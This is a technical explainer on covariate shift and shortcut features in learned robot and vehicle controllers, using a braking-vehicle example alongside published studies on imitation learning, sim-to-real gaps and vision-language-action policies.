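# Covariate shift in learned control policies: when the features that matter change between training and deployment

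## Learned controllers and how deployment differs from training

Covariate shift is a difference between training and deployment in how often a learned model receives each kind of input, while the correct output for any given input stays the same. ("Covariate" is the statistical term for an input variable.) It matters for robots, drones and vehicles because many of them now run on controllers trained in a simulator or on recorded data, and a real site never has floors, loads, lighting and obstacles in quite the same proportions. An input that the controller relied on may no longer be informative, and a condition that made no difference in training may determine whether the machine succeeds.

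### Policies and how they learn

A controller turns sensor readings into commands for motors, brakes or steering. Machine-learning researchers call it a policy, meaning a function from observations to actions. Here, the function's parameters are learned through training. The observation seldom captures the whole situation. In *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, Santana (2025) distinguishes the state, which may include the position and velocity of everything in the scene, from the partial observation available through the machine's own sensors. A feature is any property of the situation, such as speed, grip or camera angle, whether or not the policy observes it. Hidden context is a condition that affects the best action but that no sensor measures directly. The usual examples are friction and payload. A history-dependent policy uses past observations and actions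 along with the current observation, and can sometimes infer hidden context from them. For example, if a vehicle slowed only a little when it last braked, the floor is probably slippery.

The dynamics function, p(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each next state s′ when the machine takes action a in state s. A simulator is a program that approximates this function and the sensor readings. The survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) notes that engineers like simulators because they are cheap and safe, and because current ones run thousands of simulated robots in parallel.

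In reinforcement learning, the designer writes a reward function that scores each step with a number. The training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to raise the expected discounted total, E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …], where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The training data come from the policy's own trials.

Imitation learning replaces the reward with demonstrations by an expert. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, fits the policy by supervised learning, using each recorded pair of observation and expert action as a training example. For a continuous action such as a steering angle, the usual loss is the squared difference between the expert's action and the policy's. The expert can also be a program. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes networks that imitate a model predictive controller, which solves an optimisation problem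 at every time step. The network is somewhat less accurate than the controller but runs much faster.

### A vehicle that has to stop

Consider a vehicle that drives through a large building at 10 m/s. That is fast for indoors, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. With the brakes fully on, friction slows the vehicle at a rate μg, where μ is the grip between tyre and floor and g is 9.81 m/s². It therefore stops in a distance of

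v²/(2μg),

which is 6.4 m on a dry floor with μ = 0.8 and 17.0 m on a slippery one with μ = 0.3. Suppose that the simulator used only μ = 0.8, and that the policy came out of training braking 8 m before an obstacle, a margin of 1.6 m. On the slippery floor the same 8 m leave it with a speed of √(v² − 2μg·8) = √(100 − 47.1), or about 7.3 m/s, when it reaches the obstacle. It has kept more than half of its kinetic energy. Nothing in the policy has changed, and the speed and distance it observed when it began to brake were perfectly ordinary.

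Suppose the simulator also has a stripe on the floor 8 m before every obstacle, and the real building has no stripes. A policy with a camera could have learned to brake at the stripe instead of at a measured distance, and it would perform identically in the simulator. In the building, it would drive into the obstacle at 10 m/s on any floor. The stripe is a shortcut feature, meaning that it predicts the right action in the training data but does not determine it. In this example, grip is the newly important feature, and the stripe is the feature that stops being useful.

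### Covariate shift, concept shift and changed dynamics

Write x for the policy's input and y for the right output. Covariate shift means that

p_train(x) ≠ p_deploy(x), while p_train(y | x) = p_deploy(y | x).

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) illustrates covariate shift with a vision model that is trained on daytime images and then used at night. Brightness and contrast change, but a pedestrian is still a pedestrian. Concept shift is a change in p(y | x), so the same input now calls for a different output. The textbook definition of concept shift holds p(x) fixed, but in practice p(x) and p(y | x) often change together.

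The density ratio, p_deploy(x)/p_train(x), measures how many times more likely an input is in deployment than in training. If 5% of training runs and 50% of deployment runs are on a slippery floor, the ratio is 10 for the slippery runs and about 0.53 for the dry ones. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, call the largest value of the ratio C∞ and assume it is finite. When the model can represent the true relation exactly, the standard guarantee divides the effective size of the training set by C∞, so 10,000 examples count as roughly 1,000 in this case. If the training data contain no slippery floors, the ratio is infinite and the guarantee no longer bounds the error.

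Which kind of shift has occurred depends on what one counts as input. Take a vehicle at 10 m/s with an obstacle 12 m ahead. On the dry floor it can keep driving for now; on the slippery floor it should already be braking. To a policy that receives only speed and distance, the same input has acquired a different right answer, which is concept shift. Put grip among the inputs and the conflict disappears. "10 m/s, 12 m, grip 0.8: keep driving" and "10 m/s, 12 m, grip 0.3: brake" are both true in the simulator and in the building, and only the frequency of 0.3 differs. That is covariate shift. With c for the grip, the two descriptions are related by

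p(y | x) = Σ_c p(y | x, c) p(c | x).

If slippery floors go from 5% to 50% of runs, independently of speed and distance, the probability that braking is the right action for this input rises from 0.05 to 0.5, even though the rule connecting grip to braking has not changed.

The same pattern appears wherever a model lacks an important variable. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations* (Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang, 2020) gives a medical example. Obesity predicts heart disease in the general population, but a model that relies on this may do badly among former smokers, who are often underweight and at high risk. The prediction would hold if the model had both obesity and smoking as inputs. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) deliberately produces the effect by training a model on West Virginia data that omits education level and evaluating it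 in Maryland. Much of the performance loss then appears as a change in p(y | x), and an analyst who suspects the reason can add education to the inputs.

Relabelling does not remove the difficulty. If the vehicle that trained only at a grip of 0.8 had a grip sensor, it would still have no examples of how to respond to a different reading. The label does help an engineer know where to look. No amount of extra data on speed and distance can separate the two floors at the moment when braking should start, but more varied data can once grip is among the inputs. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) shows that when an unobserved variable influences both the inputs and the right output, a change in that variable can produce covariate shift and concept shift together. For example, water on the floor lowers the grip and also puts reflections into the camera image.

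A third description is changed dynamics. If the state leaves out grip, p(s′ | s, a) differs between simulator and building, because the same brake command at the same speed produces less deceleration. If the state includes grip, the dynamics function is the same in both places and only the vehicle's starting states differ. To separate such cases, *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) classifies a shift by the component that changed: the initial states, the observation mechanism, how the machine carries out its policy, the transition dynamics or the reward. In the published benchmarks and small grid-world experiments that the paper covers, the ranking of methods depends on which component changes, and no method is best in every case. Calling a controller "robust to distribution shift" therefore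 means little without saying which kind of shift.

### How actions change later inputs

Guarantees in statistical learning usually assume that new data come from the same distribution as the training data. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) notes that these guarantees stop applying when using a model changes its surroundings, as when an operator reroutes network traffic because of a congestion forecast and so invalidates the forecast. This is a special case for a forecaster but the normal case for a controller, whose purpose is to change what happens next.

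Tagliabue, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration-Efficient Guided Policy Search via Imitation of Robust Tube MPC*, a study of quadrotor control, write the probability of a whole trajectory ξ as a product over time steps:

p(ξ | π, D) = p(x₀) ∏ₜ p(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ, π(xₜ), D).

Here π is the policy, D is the domain (such as the simulator or the real world) and x is the state. A change in either π or D changes which states the machine visits. Half a second after the vehicle begins to brake on the slippery floor, it is moving at 8.5 m/s with 3.4 m to go. On the dry floor, it would have been moving at 5.2 m/s at that distance. The policy never reached 8.5 m/s with 3.4 m to go when braking from 10 m/s in the simulator, so the change in grip, which the policy doesn't observe, also changes the inputs it does observe.

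Errors in the policy can also cause covariate shift, without any change in the world. A cloned policy that deviates slightly from its expert reaches states missing from the expert's demonstrations, and its errors compound. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the methods, notes that low imitation error therefore does not guarantee success once the policy is in control. In *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025) object that much of the literature considers only this source of shift. Disturbances and errors in the model of the machine shift the distribution even when the imitation is perfect. A flawless copy of a driver who had practised only on dry floors would still hit the obstacle. Tagliabue and colleagues similarly split the expected error in deployment into the error in the training domain and the error added by the transfer. Fitting demonstrations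 in the training domain reduces only the first.

Writers on imitation learning often use "covariate shift" only for the drift that the policy's own errors cause. That usage fits the definition above, because the expert's action for each state stays the same while the states the policy visits change. Wibowo and colleagues prefer to treat a change in the visited states as an effect of some underlying change. Their caution is sound for diagnosis, because unfamiliar speeds near an obstacle are not enough to tell whether the floor or the policy is the cause.

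### Relevance and reliance

Relevance is how much the best action depends on a feature over a given range of conditions. Reliance is how much the trained policy's action depends on that feature, whether or not the best action does.

In the braking example, the best action is to start braking as late as a safe stop allows, so the relevance of grip is how much stopping distance varies with it. If grip ranges from 0.3 to 0.8, stopping distance varies by 10.6 m at 10 m/s but only about 0.4 m at 2 m/s. If grip ranges only from 0.7 to 0.8, the variation at 10 m/s is 0.9 m, which is within the policy's 1.6 m margin. If grip is always 0.8, its relevance is zero. Whether grip matters therefore depends on the range of grips and the range of speeds. Below about 6.9 m/s, braking at 8 m is early enough even on the slippery floor, so a cautious trial run at 5 m/s in the real building would stop safely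 and not reveal the collision that occurs at 10 m/s.

Painting over the stripe would not change when the vehicle should brake, in the simulator or anywhere else, so its relevance is zero. The policy may still rely on it completely. Grip is the opposite case, because its relevance rises from zero in training to 10.6 m in deployment while the policy's reliance on it stays at zero. Neither mismatch lowers the policy's reward in the simulator, so a policy can have both and still score well in training.

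### Sources of the sim-to-real gap

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a policy's performance in simulation and on the real system. Aljalbout and colleagues call this the performance gap and define it as |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|, where J is the expected discounted reward. They distinguish it from the reality gap, which is the difference between the two environments themselves. The distinction is useful because a policy can transfer from an inexact simulator if it tolerates the differences. Domain randomization, which draws the simulator's parameters at random during training, is one way to get such a policy. A small performance gap is not enough to make a controller fit for use, because a controller that fails equally often in simulation and on the real system has no gap.

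The survey lists dynamics among the most important sources of difference between training and deployment. Friction, mass and inertia are hard to measure and may change over time. Real contacts stick, slip and separate, while simulators replace them with point contacts and simplified friction laws to save computation. Few simulators model the battery, whose voltage drops under load and reduces the available motor torque. Even fewer model the effects of wear and heat.

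Simulated sensors also introduce errors. Many simulated cameras are idealised pinholes without lens flare or rolling-shutter distortion, and simulated noise is often Gaussian with a fixed variance, whereas real noise depends on motion, temperature, lighting and the surface in view. In most simulators, a motor delivers its torque instantly and in proportion to the command. Real actuators lag, have dead zones and backlash, and are subject to the manufacturer's filters and limits, which the engineer often cannot inspect. Even small discrepancies can cause a collision. If the vehicle's brakes respond 0.2 s late, it travels 2 m before it starts to slow down and hits the obstacle at about 2.4 m/s, even on the floor it was trained for.

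Scene content affects both the physics and the images. Simulated scenes tend to have clean layouts, coarse geometry and generic materials, and the survey focuses mostly on what they leave out, such as irregular terrain or fine surface texture. A scene can also contain a regularity that no real building shares, as the stripe shows. The survey also lists choices in the design of the whole system: communication delays, safety cut-offs that exist only on the real machine, and rewards that use information available only in simulation, such as exact collisions.

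Its method for successful transfer starts with a simulation that represents all the variables relevant to the application. For the braking vehicle, the designer must identify grip as one of those variables before training begins and let it vary in the simulation.

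## Finding the inputs a controller relies on for the wrong reason

Engineers can tell whether a vehicle brakes at the stripe or at a measured distance by editing the scene, but not by looking at its reward in the simulator. If they move the stripe to 12 m before the obstacle and change nothing else, a vehicle that measures distance still brakes at 8 m, while one that relies on the stripe brakes at 12 m.

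### Changing one factor at a time

The engineer first lists the factors that describe a situation, which for the indoor vehicle might be speed, distance, grip, floor markings, lighting, camera height and the previous brake command. She then takes a set of ordinary situations, changes one factor while holding the rest fixed, and records how much the policy's action changes and whether the run still succeeds. A change in action is a fault only if the right action stayed the same, so the policy should respond when the obstacle moves but not when the floor stripe does.

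Feeding the policy both a recorded observation and an edited copy shows how the edit changes its immediate response, with everything else equal. Measuring success requires a full run. After the first different action, the vehicle's speed and position also differ, so a long run mixes the effect of the edit with the effects of everything that followed.

The engineer also needs to test combinations that never occurred in training. If instruction A always came with camera A and instruction B with camera B, the informative tests are A with camera B and B with camera A. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) reports both the success rate on these crossed tests and the shortcut rate, which is the share of runs in which the robot attempts the task paired with that camera in training. A low success rate alone does not show that a model relies on the camera. One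 model, SmolVLA, succeeded in only 10% of crossed runs in a simulated task, but its shortcut rate was 0%, so it was failing for some other reason.

They also propose a cheaper check that needs no runs. It takes recorded images, swaps the instruction, and compares the network's internal values h with their averages for the two familiar pairings, c_task (same instruction) and c_cue (same camera):

m = (‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖.

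A positive m means the internal values are closer to those for the familiar camera pairing. Across 21 combinations of model and camera difference, m and the shortcut rate gave similar rankings (Kendall's τ = 0.83), so m is useful for choosing between models, but it does not replace a measured failure rate.

### Why training produces shortcuts

A shortcut feature costs the policy almost nothing during training. *APT* (2026) gives the argument for vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce robot movements; *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) had made it earlier. Let v be the image, ℓ the instruction and a the action, and let H be entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Then

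0 ≤ H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

The middle term measures how much reading the instruction improves prediction of the action. It cannot exceed the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. Suppose 99% of the training images fit only one instruction and 1% fit two equally likely ones. The remaining uncertainty then averages 0.01 bits, so never reading the instruction worsens a policy's predictions by at most 0.01 bits on average.

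*LangForce* (2026) found that instructions can add little to a model's success rate on familiar tasks. Across 24 simulated household tasks, a model trained without any instructions succeeded in 44.6% of runs, compared with 47.8% for the same model trained with them. An engineer who saw only the 47.8% would have no reason to suspect that the instructions contributed so little.

The inequality shows that training puts little pressure on the policy to use the instruction, but not that the policy will learn the shortcut. *APT* argues that it will because a function of the image alone is simpler than a function of image and instruction, and gradient descent tends to find simple functions first. This is plausible, but the tendency is not guaranteed to hold and depends on the network.

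### Robot arms that follow the camera

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, traced the problem to how large robot datasets are assembled. Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of over a million episodes, pools sub-datasets that different groups recorded independently. The researchers examined 27 of these and found that each had little variety in its images and most had fewer than ten distinct tasks. Of 182,158 tasks, only 165 appeared in more than one sub-dataset. Correlations also arose within a single laboratory's recordings. In one sub-dataset, people moving about the room changed the background as the robot went from one task to the next, so the background predicted the task.

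The researchers saw the consequence when they tested three policies trained on the collection in a simulator. They told each one to put a spoon on a towel, a task from the Bridge sub-dataset. All three instead picked up a Coke can, a task found only in the RT-1 sub-dataset.

Their mathematical model has two equally large sub-datasets. Let u be the factors that determine the right action, such as the instruction, and v those that don't, such as the camera viewpoint. Within each sub-dataset u and v are independent. The two sub-datasets share no values of u and no values of v. In the pooled data, learning v reveals which sub-dataset an episode came from, and that reveals something about u. The mutual information I(u, v) is exactly 1 bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. The entropies are H(u) = [H(u₁) + H(u₂)]/2 + 1 and likewise for v. Dividing the mutual information by the average of the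 two entropies gives

2I(u, v) / [H(u) + H(v)] = 4 / (C + 4),

where C = H(u₁) + H(u₂) + H(v₁) + H(v₂) is the summed entropy within the sub-datasets. With one instruction and one viewpoint in each, C = 0 and the ratio is 1: the viewpoint determines the instruction. With four equally likely instructions and four equally likely viewpoints in each, every term is 2 bits, C = 8 and the ratio is 0.33.

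Despite the fall from 1 to 0.33, the mutual information is still 1 bit, and the viewpoint still identifies the sub-dataset without error. A policy can still rely on this correlation, although variety has made it a smaller part of what there is to learn.

Overlap between the sub-datasets can remove the correlation between u and v. Xing and colleagues give a bound that falls to zero when the two sub-datasets share all their values of u and v. As stated, the bound is too optimistic, because it depends on which values occur but not on how often. Suppose that one site uses camera 1 in 90% of its runs and, independently, instruction 1 in 90%, while a second site uses camera 2 and instruction 2 in the same proportions. Every value occurs at both sites, so the bound is zero. Yet camera and instruction match in 82% of the pooled runs, which gives 0.32 bits of mutual information. The sites need to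 use the values in similar proportions, so adding a few episodes from the other viewpoint will not remove the correlation.

Xing and colleagues ran a controlled experiment in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which an arm moves a bowl to a plate and the instruction names where the bowl starts. In training, they paired one range of viewpoints with one set of bowl positions and a second range with a second set, then tested the policies with the pairings swapped. They trained three models: Diffusion Policy, which receives no instruction; MiniVLA, a small vision-language-action model; and π0, a larger one pretrained on a lot of robot data. When the viewpoint ranges were narrow and far apart, all three models relied on the viewpoint and never succeeded in the swapped tests. Widening the ranges or bringing them closer together led to some successes in every model. More variety in bowl positions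 helped the two models that read instructions but not Diffusion Policy. Because the researchers chose viewpoint settings around the point where behaviour changed, the experiment shows what makes a policy more likely to learn a shortcut but doesn't measure how often shortcuts occur in practice.

More variety also made things worse in one case. The researchers went from two viewpoints to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, which turned two correlated groups into ten, and MiniVLA's success in the crossed tests fell to zero.

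Gerigk and colleagues repeated the viewpoint experiment with two tasks. With the largest difference in viewpoint, π0 succeeded in 70% of runs on the familiar pairings and 0% on the crossed ones, with a shortcut rate of 99%. For the later π0.5, the figures were 66%, 0% and 100%. Good earlier training data therefore did not protect π0.5 from a correlation in the data used to fine-tune it, although Xing and colleagues credit its generalisation to its carefully controlled training data. The fine-tuning data were not the whole cause, since SmolVLA trained on the same demonstrations and had a shortcut rate of 0%. When SmolVLA was built with an older vision-language network, the rate was 45%.

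Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on a real robot arm with 20 demonstrations of moving a tissue bag, filmed by the left camera, and 20 of moving a snack bag, filmed by the right. Both bags were on the table every time. They then swapped the cameras and had people score each run from 0 (the robot attempted the instructed task) to 1 (it clearly performed the other task). The average score was 0.6, and the success rate was 20%. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed by both cameras, lowered the average score to 0 and raised the success rate to 75%.

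When new demonstrations are too expensive, the engineer can alter the old ones. The researchers used an image-synthesis model to render each recorded frame as the other camera would have seen it, which reduced the score to 0.15 and raised success to 55%. In a separate experiment, they cut objects out of the images, filled in the background and pasted in objects from the other sub-dataset. The score on the real arm fell from 0.8 to about 0.25. Each condition had ten trials, so the direction of these results is more reliable than the exact figures. Real demonstrations did better than synthetic views, but the two also differed in the objects they showed.

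Gerigk and colleagues changed the training instead of the data. They attached a classifier that predicts the task from the visual features, and reversed its gradient so that the visual part of the network learns features that make the classifier fail. This makes the image an unstable guide to the task, so the instruction becomes a better one. For π0, success on the crossed pairings rose from 0% to 48% and the shortcut rate fell from 99% to 0%, with almost no loss on the familiar pairings. For π0.5, the shortcut rate stayed at about 90% in one of three training runs. The researchers also used success on the crossed pairings to tune the strength of the method, so an engineer using it must already have suspected the shortcut and built the test.

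After this training, a simple classifier could still identify the task from π0's visual features. Finding a cue inside a network therefore does not show that the policy relies on it. Testing that requires changing the cue and observing whether the action changes.

The wording of the instruction and the robot's own recent movements belong on the list of factors, along with the camera image. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) examines the reverse case, in which the instruction triggers a familiar movement and overrides what the camera shows. *PerturBot* (Liu, Sima et al., 2026) describes a familiar noun triggering the operation it went with in training even after the verb has changed, and a gripper that closes on nothing and lifts anyway.

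### CoinRun, the early case in reinforcement learning

The best-known demonstration outside imitation learning is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a video game with a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents still avoided obstacles and enemies competently, but they ran to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin. The reward function was correct throughout, but in training it did not distinguish reaching the coin from going right.

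In a maze variant, agents trained to reach a yellow line and were then tested with a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem 89% of the time. Colour and shape were perfectly correlated in training, and only the test that separated them showed that the agents relied more on colour than on shape.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that spreading coins over the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Later work is more careful about measurement. *CoinRun* (2023) found that a standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels, but an agent for which the coin made no difference would have run into it in 55.50%. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also scores its agents on the suspected wrong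 goal, to check that a low reward comes from pursuing that goal and not from general incompetence. For the vehicle, the same two precautions are comparing it with a policy that cannot see the feature and checking that its failures are those the suspected shortcut would produce.

### The previous action as a misleading input

Suppose the braking vehicle makes ten decisions per second and learns by behaviour cloning. One recorded run has 87 decisions to keep driving, followed by 13 to brake. A policy that only repeats the previous command agrees with the expert on 99 of these 100 decisions. When that policy controls the vehicle, it starts by driving and never brakes.

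de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the problem with a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that sees the light can learn to brake only when it is on. Hiding the dashboard removes information and makes the policy better. They call this causal misidentification, because the policy treats an effect of braking as its cause.

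The paper's experiments added the previous action to the observations in five simple control tasks and games. Policies with this extra input needed many more demonstrations to match the policies without it, or never matched them. In Pong, the policies with the extra input had lower error on held-out demonstrations but scored worse in play. The paper also cites a driving study in a realistic video game, where a policy that received the car's past positions predicted the expert's actions better but averaged 6.5 collisions, against 3.4 without them, though results varied widely between runs.

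*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes this loop in a car that has learned to copy its last command. If the car brakes once by mistake, the next observation includes that braking command, so it brakes again. The previous command was nearly always right in the demonstrations because it came from the expert, but in deployment it comes from the policy and can carry the policy's mistakes forward.

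### How errors compound

Let T be the number of decisions in a run and ε the policy's error rate on states from the expert's own runs. If each decision can cost at most 1, then cloning satisfies

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε,

where J is now the total cost of a run and π* is the expert. The reasoning is that the policy has T chances to make its first mistake, and in the worst case every decision after that is wrong too, because the expert never demonstrated how to recover. For T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound allows 10 wrong decisions per run. Without compounding it would be Tε = 0.1. If the run becomes twice as long, the first figure quadruples and the second only doubles.

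DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, achieves the smaller growth by collecting data from the states the policy itself reaches. The policy drives, the expert labels those states with the right action, and the policy trains on all the data collected so far. This repeats until the policy has learned to recover from its own mistakes. The bound is uTε, where ε is now measured on the policy's own states and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. On the dry floor, an expert could still stop the vehicle after one late braking decision, which uses 1 m of its 1.6 m margin, but not after two, which use 2 m. When a mistake is that hard to reverse, u is large and the bound guarantees little.

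The labelling is also laborious, because a person has to state the right action, often quickly, for situations that the policy's mistakes have created. *Stable-BC* (Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues, 2024) avoids this labelling by adding a penalty to the cloning loss. It approximates the change in the deviation z from the demonstrated states as ż = Az, and penalises the policy whenever an eigenvalue of A has a positive real part, since such deviations grow. The guarantee is local, and computing all of A requires a model of the environment. Without one, the paper's bound on the deviation grows exponentially with time.

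### Causal confusion or too little data?

Spencer and colleagues reject the causal diagnosis because the policy in de Haan and colleagues' experiments observes every variable that matters, which rules out a hidden common cause. Given unlimited data covering every combination of inputs, and a model able to represent the expert, cloning would learn that the previous action is irrelevant. They attribute the failure to limited data or to misspecification, meaning that no setting of the model's parameters reproduces the expert. The policy's remaining errors then fall where feedback makes them most harmful. They report that cloning performed reasonably when they repeated such experiments with better optimisation and different models.

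They concede the case in which the expert acts on something the policy cannot observe. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the dashboard example as such a case, in which the hazard that made the driver brake is a hidden cause of both the braking and the light. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether the policy's observations include what the expert reacted to.

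The remedy depends on whether the demonstrator could sense something the policy cannot. Suppose the human driver can feel that the floor is slippery, but the vehicle has no grip sensor. An early brake command in the demonstrations is then valid evidence of low grip, which the policy can use. In service, the command reflects only the policy's own estimate. This is concept shift, and more demonstrations of the same sort will not correct it. If nothing is hidden from the policy, more examples of the moment when braking begins should close the gap. An engineer can collect some of these examples to find out which case applies.

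De Haan and colleagues' remedy automates the intervention test. They train one network with random subsets of its n inputs masked, which gives a policy for each of the 2ⁿ subsets, and then run it with different masks to find which subset gives the most reward. On two of the control tasks, this identified the true causes within tens of episodes. In expert-query mode, it needed far fewer labels than DAgger, which took hundreds on one task and tens of thousands on the other to reach a similar reward. The method needs each input to correspond to one factor, and performance fell when the researchers mixed the inputs by a fixed rotation.

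### Three regimes

Spencer and colleagues classify imitation problems by whether the model can reproduce the expert and whether the expert visited the states that the policy will reach. The example figures below use T = 100, ε = 0.001, u = 1 and a largest density ratio of C = 10 between the policy's states and the expert's.

| Regime | Conditions | What works | Bound on extra cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
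| Easy | The model can reproduce the expert | Cloning with enough data | Approaches 0 |
| Goldilocks | It cannot, but the expert visited every state the policy reaches | Cloning | TCuε = 1 |
| | | ALICE, with a simulator | Tuε = 0.1 |
| Hard | It cannot, and the expert never visited some of those states | Cloning | T²ε = 10 |
| | | DAgger, with an expert on call | uTε = 0.1 |

ALICE (Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts) is a proposed method for the Goldilocks regime. It runs the current policy in a simulator to see which states it visits, gives more weight to the recorded demonstrations from those states, then retrains the policy and repeats. Other versions match the states that follow each action, with or without the reweighting. The 0.1 figure assumes an exact density ratio and an error rate of 0.001 on the reweighted data; an average error γ in the ratio adds Tuγ.

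The case for ALICE is theoretical, because plain cloning already came close to the expert on nearly every standard benchmark task and left ALICE little to improve. ALICE also needs a simulator that produces the states the policy will meet in service. If the simulated floor always has a grip of 0.8, ALICE will prepare the policy only for its own mistakes on a dry floor. And a demonstrator who always brakes with 8 m to go never shows what to do at 10 m/s with 6 m to go, so the problem falls in the hard regime unless somebody deliberately records late braking.

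### Factors that interact

Suppose every obstacle in the simulator has a lamp above it and a stripe in front, and the policy brakes when it sees either. Removing only the stripe or only the lamp doesn't change the policy's behavior, so testing one factor at a time reveals no reliance on either. But in a building without stripes or lamps, the vehicle hits the obstacle at 10 m/s. Benchmarks that perturb one factor at a time can miss the same failure.

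Gerigk and colleagues found that adding a second cue greatly increased one model's shortcut rate on a real two-armed robot that placed a cup to the left or right. When only the cup's colour matched the instruction in training, the rate was 17.5%. When a towel in the background matched it too, the rate was 100%. They did not separate the towel from the cup in the second test, so the towel alone may have been enough. Testing each cue against the instruction separately, and then both together, would show whether it was.

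De Haan and colleagues' search over masks has a related limit. It scores a subset of inputs by adding up one weight per input, so it can't account for two inputs that matter only in combination.

Testing every combination of factors is rarely possible. Ten factors with two settings each give 10 single changes, 45 pairs of changes, and 1,024 combinations in all. The engineer should first test pairs that always occurred together in training, like the stripe and the lamp, because the policy could not have learned to separate them from that data alone. The physics of the task suggests other pairs. For example, grip matters most at high speed, so the engineer should vary it at the highest speed the vehicle will reach.

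## Finding the inputs that training taught the controller to ignore

If an engineer lowers the grip in simulation and the policy still brakes at 8 m, this is a fault only if the lower grip changed the best action. The policy is right to ignore the colour of the ceiling, for example, because it doesn't affect the best action. It also helps to know why training produced no response. The feature may never have varied in the training data, it may have varied without changing the best action, or an easier feature may have carried the same information.

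### Features that never varied

Take a linear policy with two inputs,

a = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

and suppose that x₁ varies in training while x₂ always equals c. On the training data, the policy's output is (w₀ + w₂c) + w₁x₁. The data therefore determine the sum w₀ + w₂c but not its two parts. If c = 2 and the sum is 10, then w₀ = 6 with w₂ = 2 fits exactly as well as w₀ = 10 with w₂ = 0. Another million examples with x₂ = 2 would not separate them.

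In deployment, x₂ changes by some amount Δ. The true rule and the learned rule agree at c, so the right action differs from the policy's action by

(true w₂ − learned w₂) × Δ.

With a true weight of 2, a learned weight of 0 and a change of 3, the error is 6. A policy that had learned w₀ = 0 and w₂ = 5 would also fit the training data perfectly, but it would overreact to the change. Its error would be −9, which is worse than ignoring the change.

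Which of these policies training produces depends on how the engineer prepares the inputs. Engineers usually centre each input by subtracting its training average, which makes x₂ zero in every training example. The gradient of the loss with respect to w₂ is then zero, so w₂ keeps its starting value unless weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks it. The same ambiguity exists in the first layer of a neural network, where each unit adds a bias to its weighted inputs.

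Suppose the braking vehicle has a grip sensor but is trained only on the dry floor, where the grip μ is 0.8. At 10 m/s, its stopping distance is 5.1/μ metres, which is linear in x₂ = 1/μ with a true weight of 5.1. On the slippery floor, 1/μ rises from 1.25 to 3.33. If the learned weight is 0, the vehicle brakes 5.1 × 2.08 = 10.6 m too late to keep its usual margin, even though the sensor works perfectly.

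If the input is not centred and both weights start at zero, gradient descent keeps w₂ equal to c·w₀ throughout training. A policy trained this way to brake at 8 m on the dry floor will brake at 16.1 m on the slippery floor if its input is 1/μ. If its input is μ, it will brake at 6.0 m, which is later than on the dry floor. Both policies perform perfectly in training, which never included a slippery floor.

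Small variations in x₂ during training help only a little in estimating its weight, w₂. If x₂ is uncorrelated with x₁ and the expert's actions contain noise of variance σ², the least-squares estimate of w₂ from n examples has a variance of about σ²/(n·Var(x₂)). Lowering the grip from 0.8 to 0.7 changes 1/μ by 0.18, while lowering it to the slippery floor's value changes 1/μ by 2.08. An engineer who recorded only the narrow range would need well over 100 times as many runs to estimate the effect of grip as precisely as one who included the slippery floor.

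Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How to Better Train VLAs*, describe a case of nearly constant inputs from a robotics competition at the 2026 ICRA conference. Some tasks needed only one arm of a two-armed humanoid, and the other arm hardly moved in the demonstrations. When the winning team kept the idle arm's readings among the inputs in early simulation trials, small displacements of that arm could eventually destabilise the whole policy, including the working arm. Two teams removed the idle arm from both the inputs and the predicted actions, which makes the learned weight zero by design. The teams differed in many other ways, so their scores do not show how much this change helped. Removing an input is safe only if it will stay irrelevant in service. An engineer who removed the grip reading for the same reason would make the policy's failure on slippery floors permanent.

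### Features that varied without changing the best action

Suppose that grip ranges from 0.7 to 0.8 in training and the expert always brakes at 8 m, because that is early enough on all of those floors. The data now determine that the weight on grip is zero. This weight is correct throughout the training range but wrong at 0.3. More runs between 0.7 and 0.8 would only make the estimate of zero more precise. Reinforcement learning has the same problem if its reward depends only on whether the vehicle stops in time, because every training run that brakes at 8 m gets the same reward whatever the grip.

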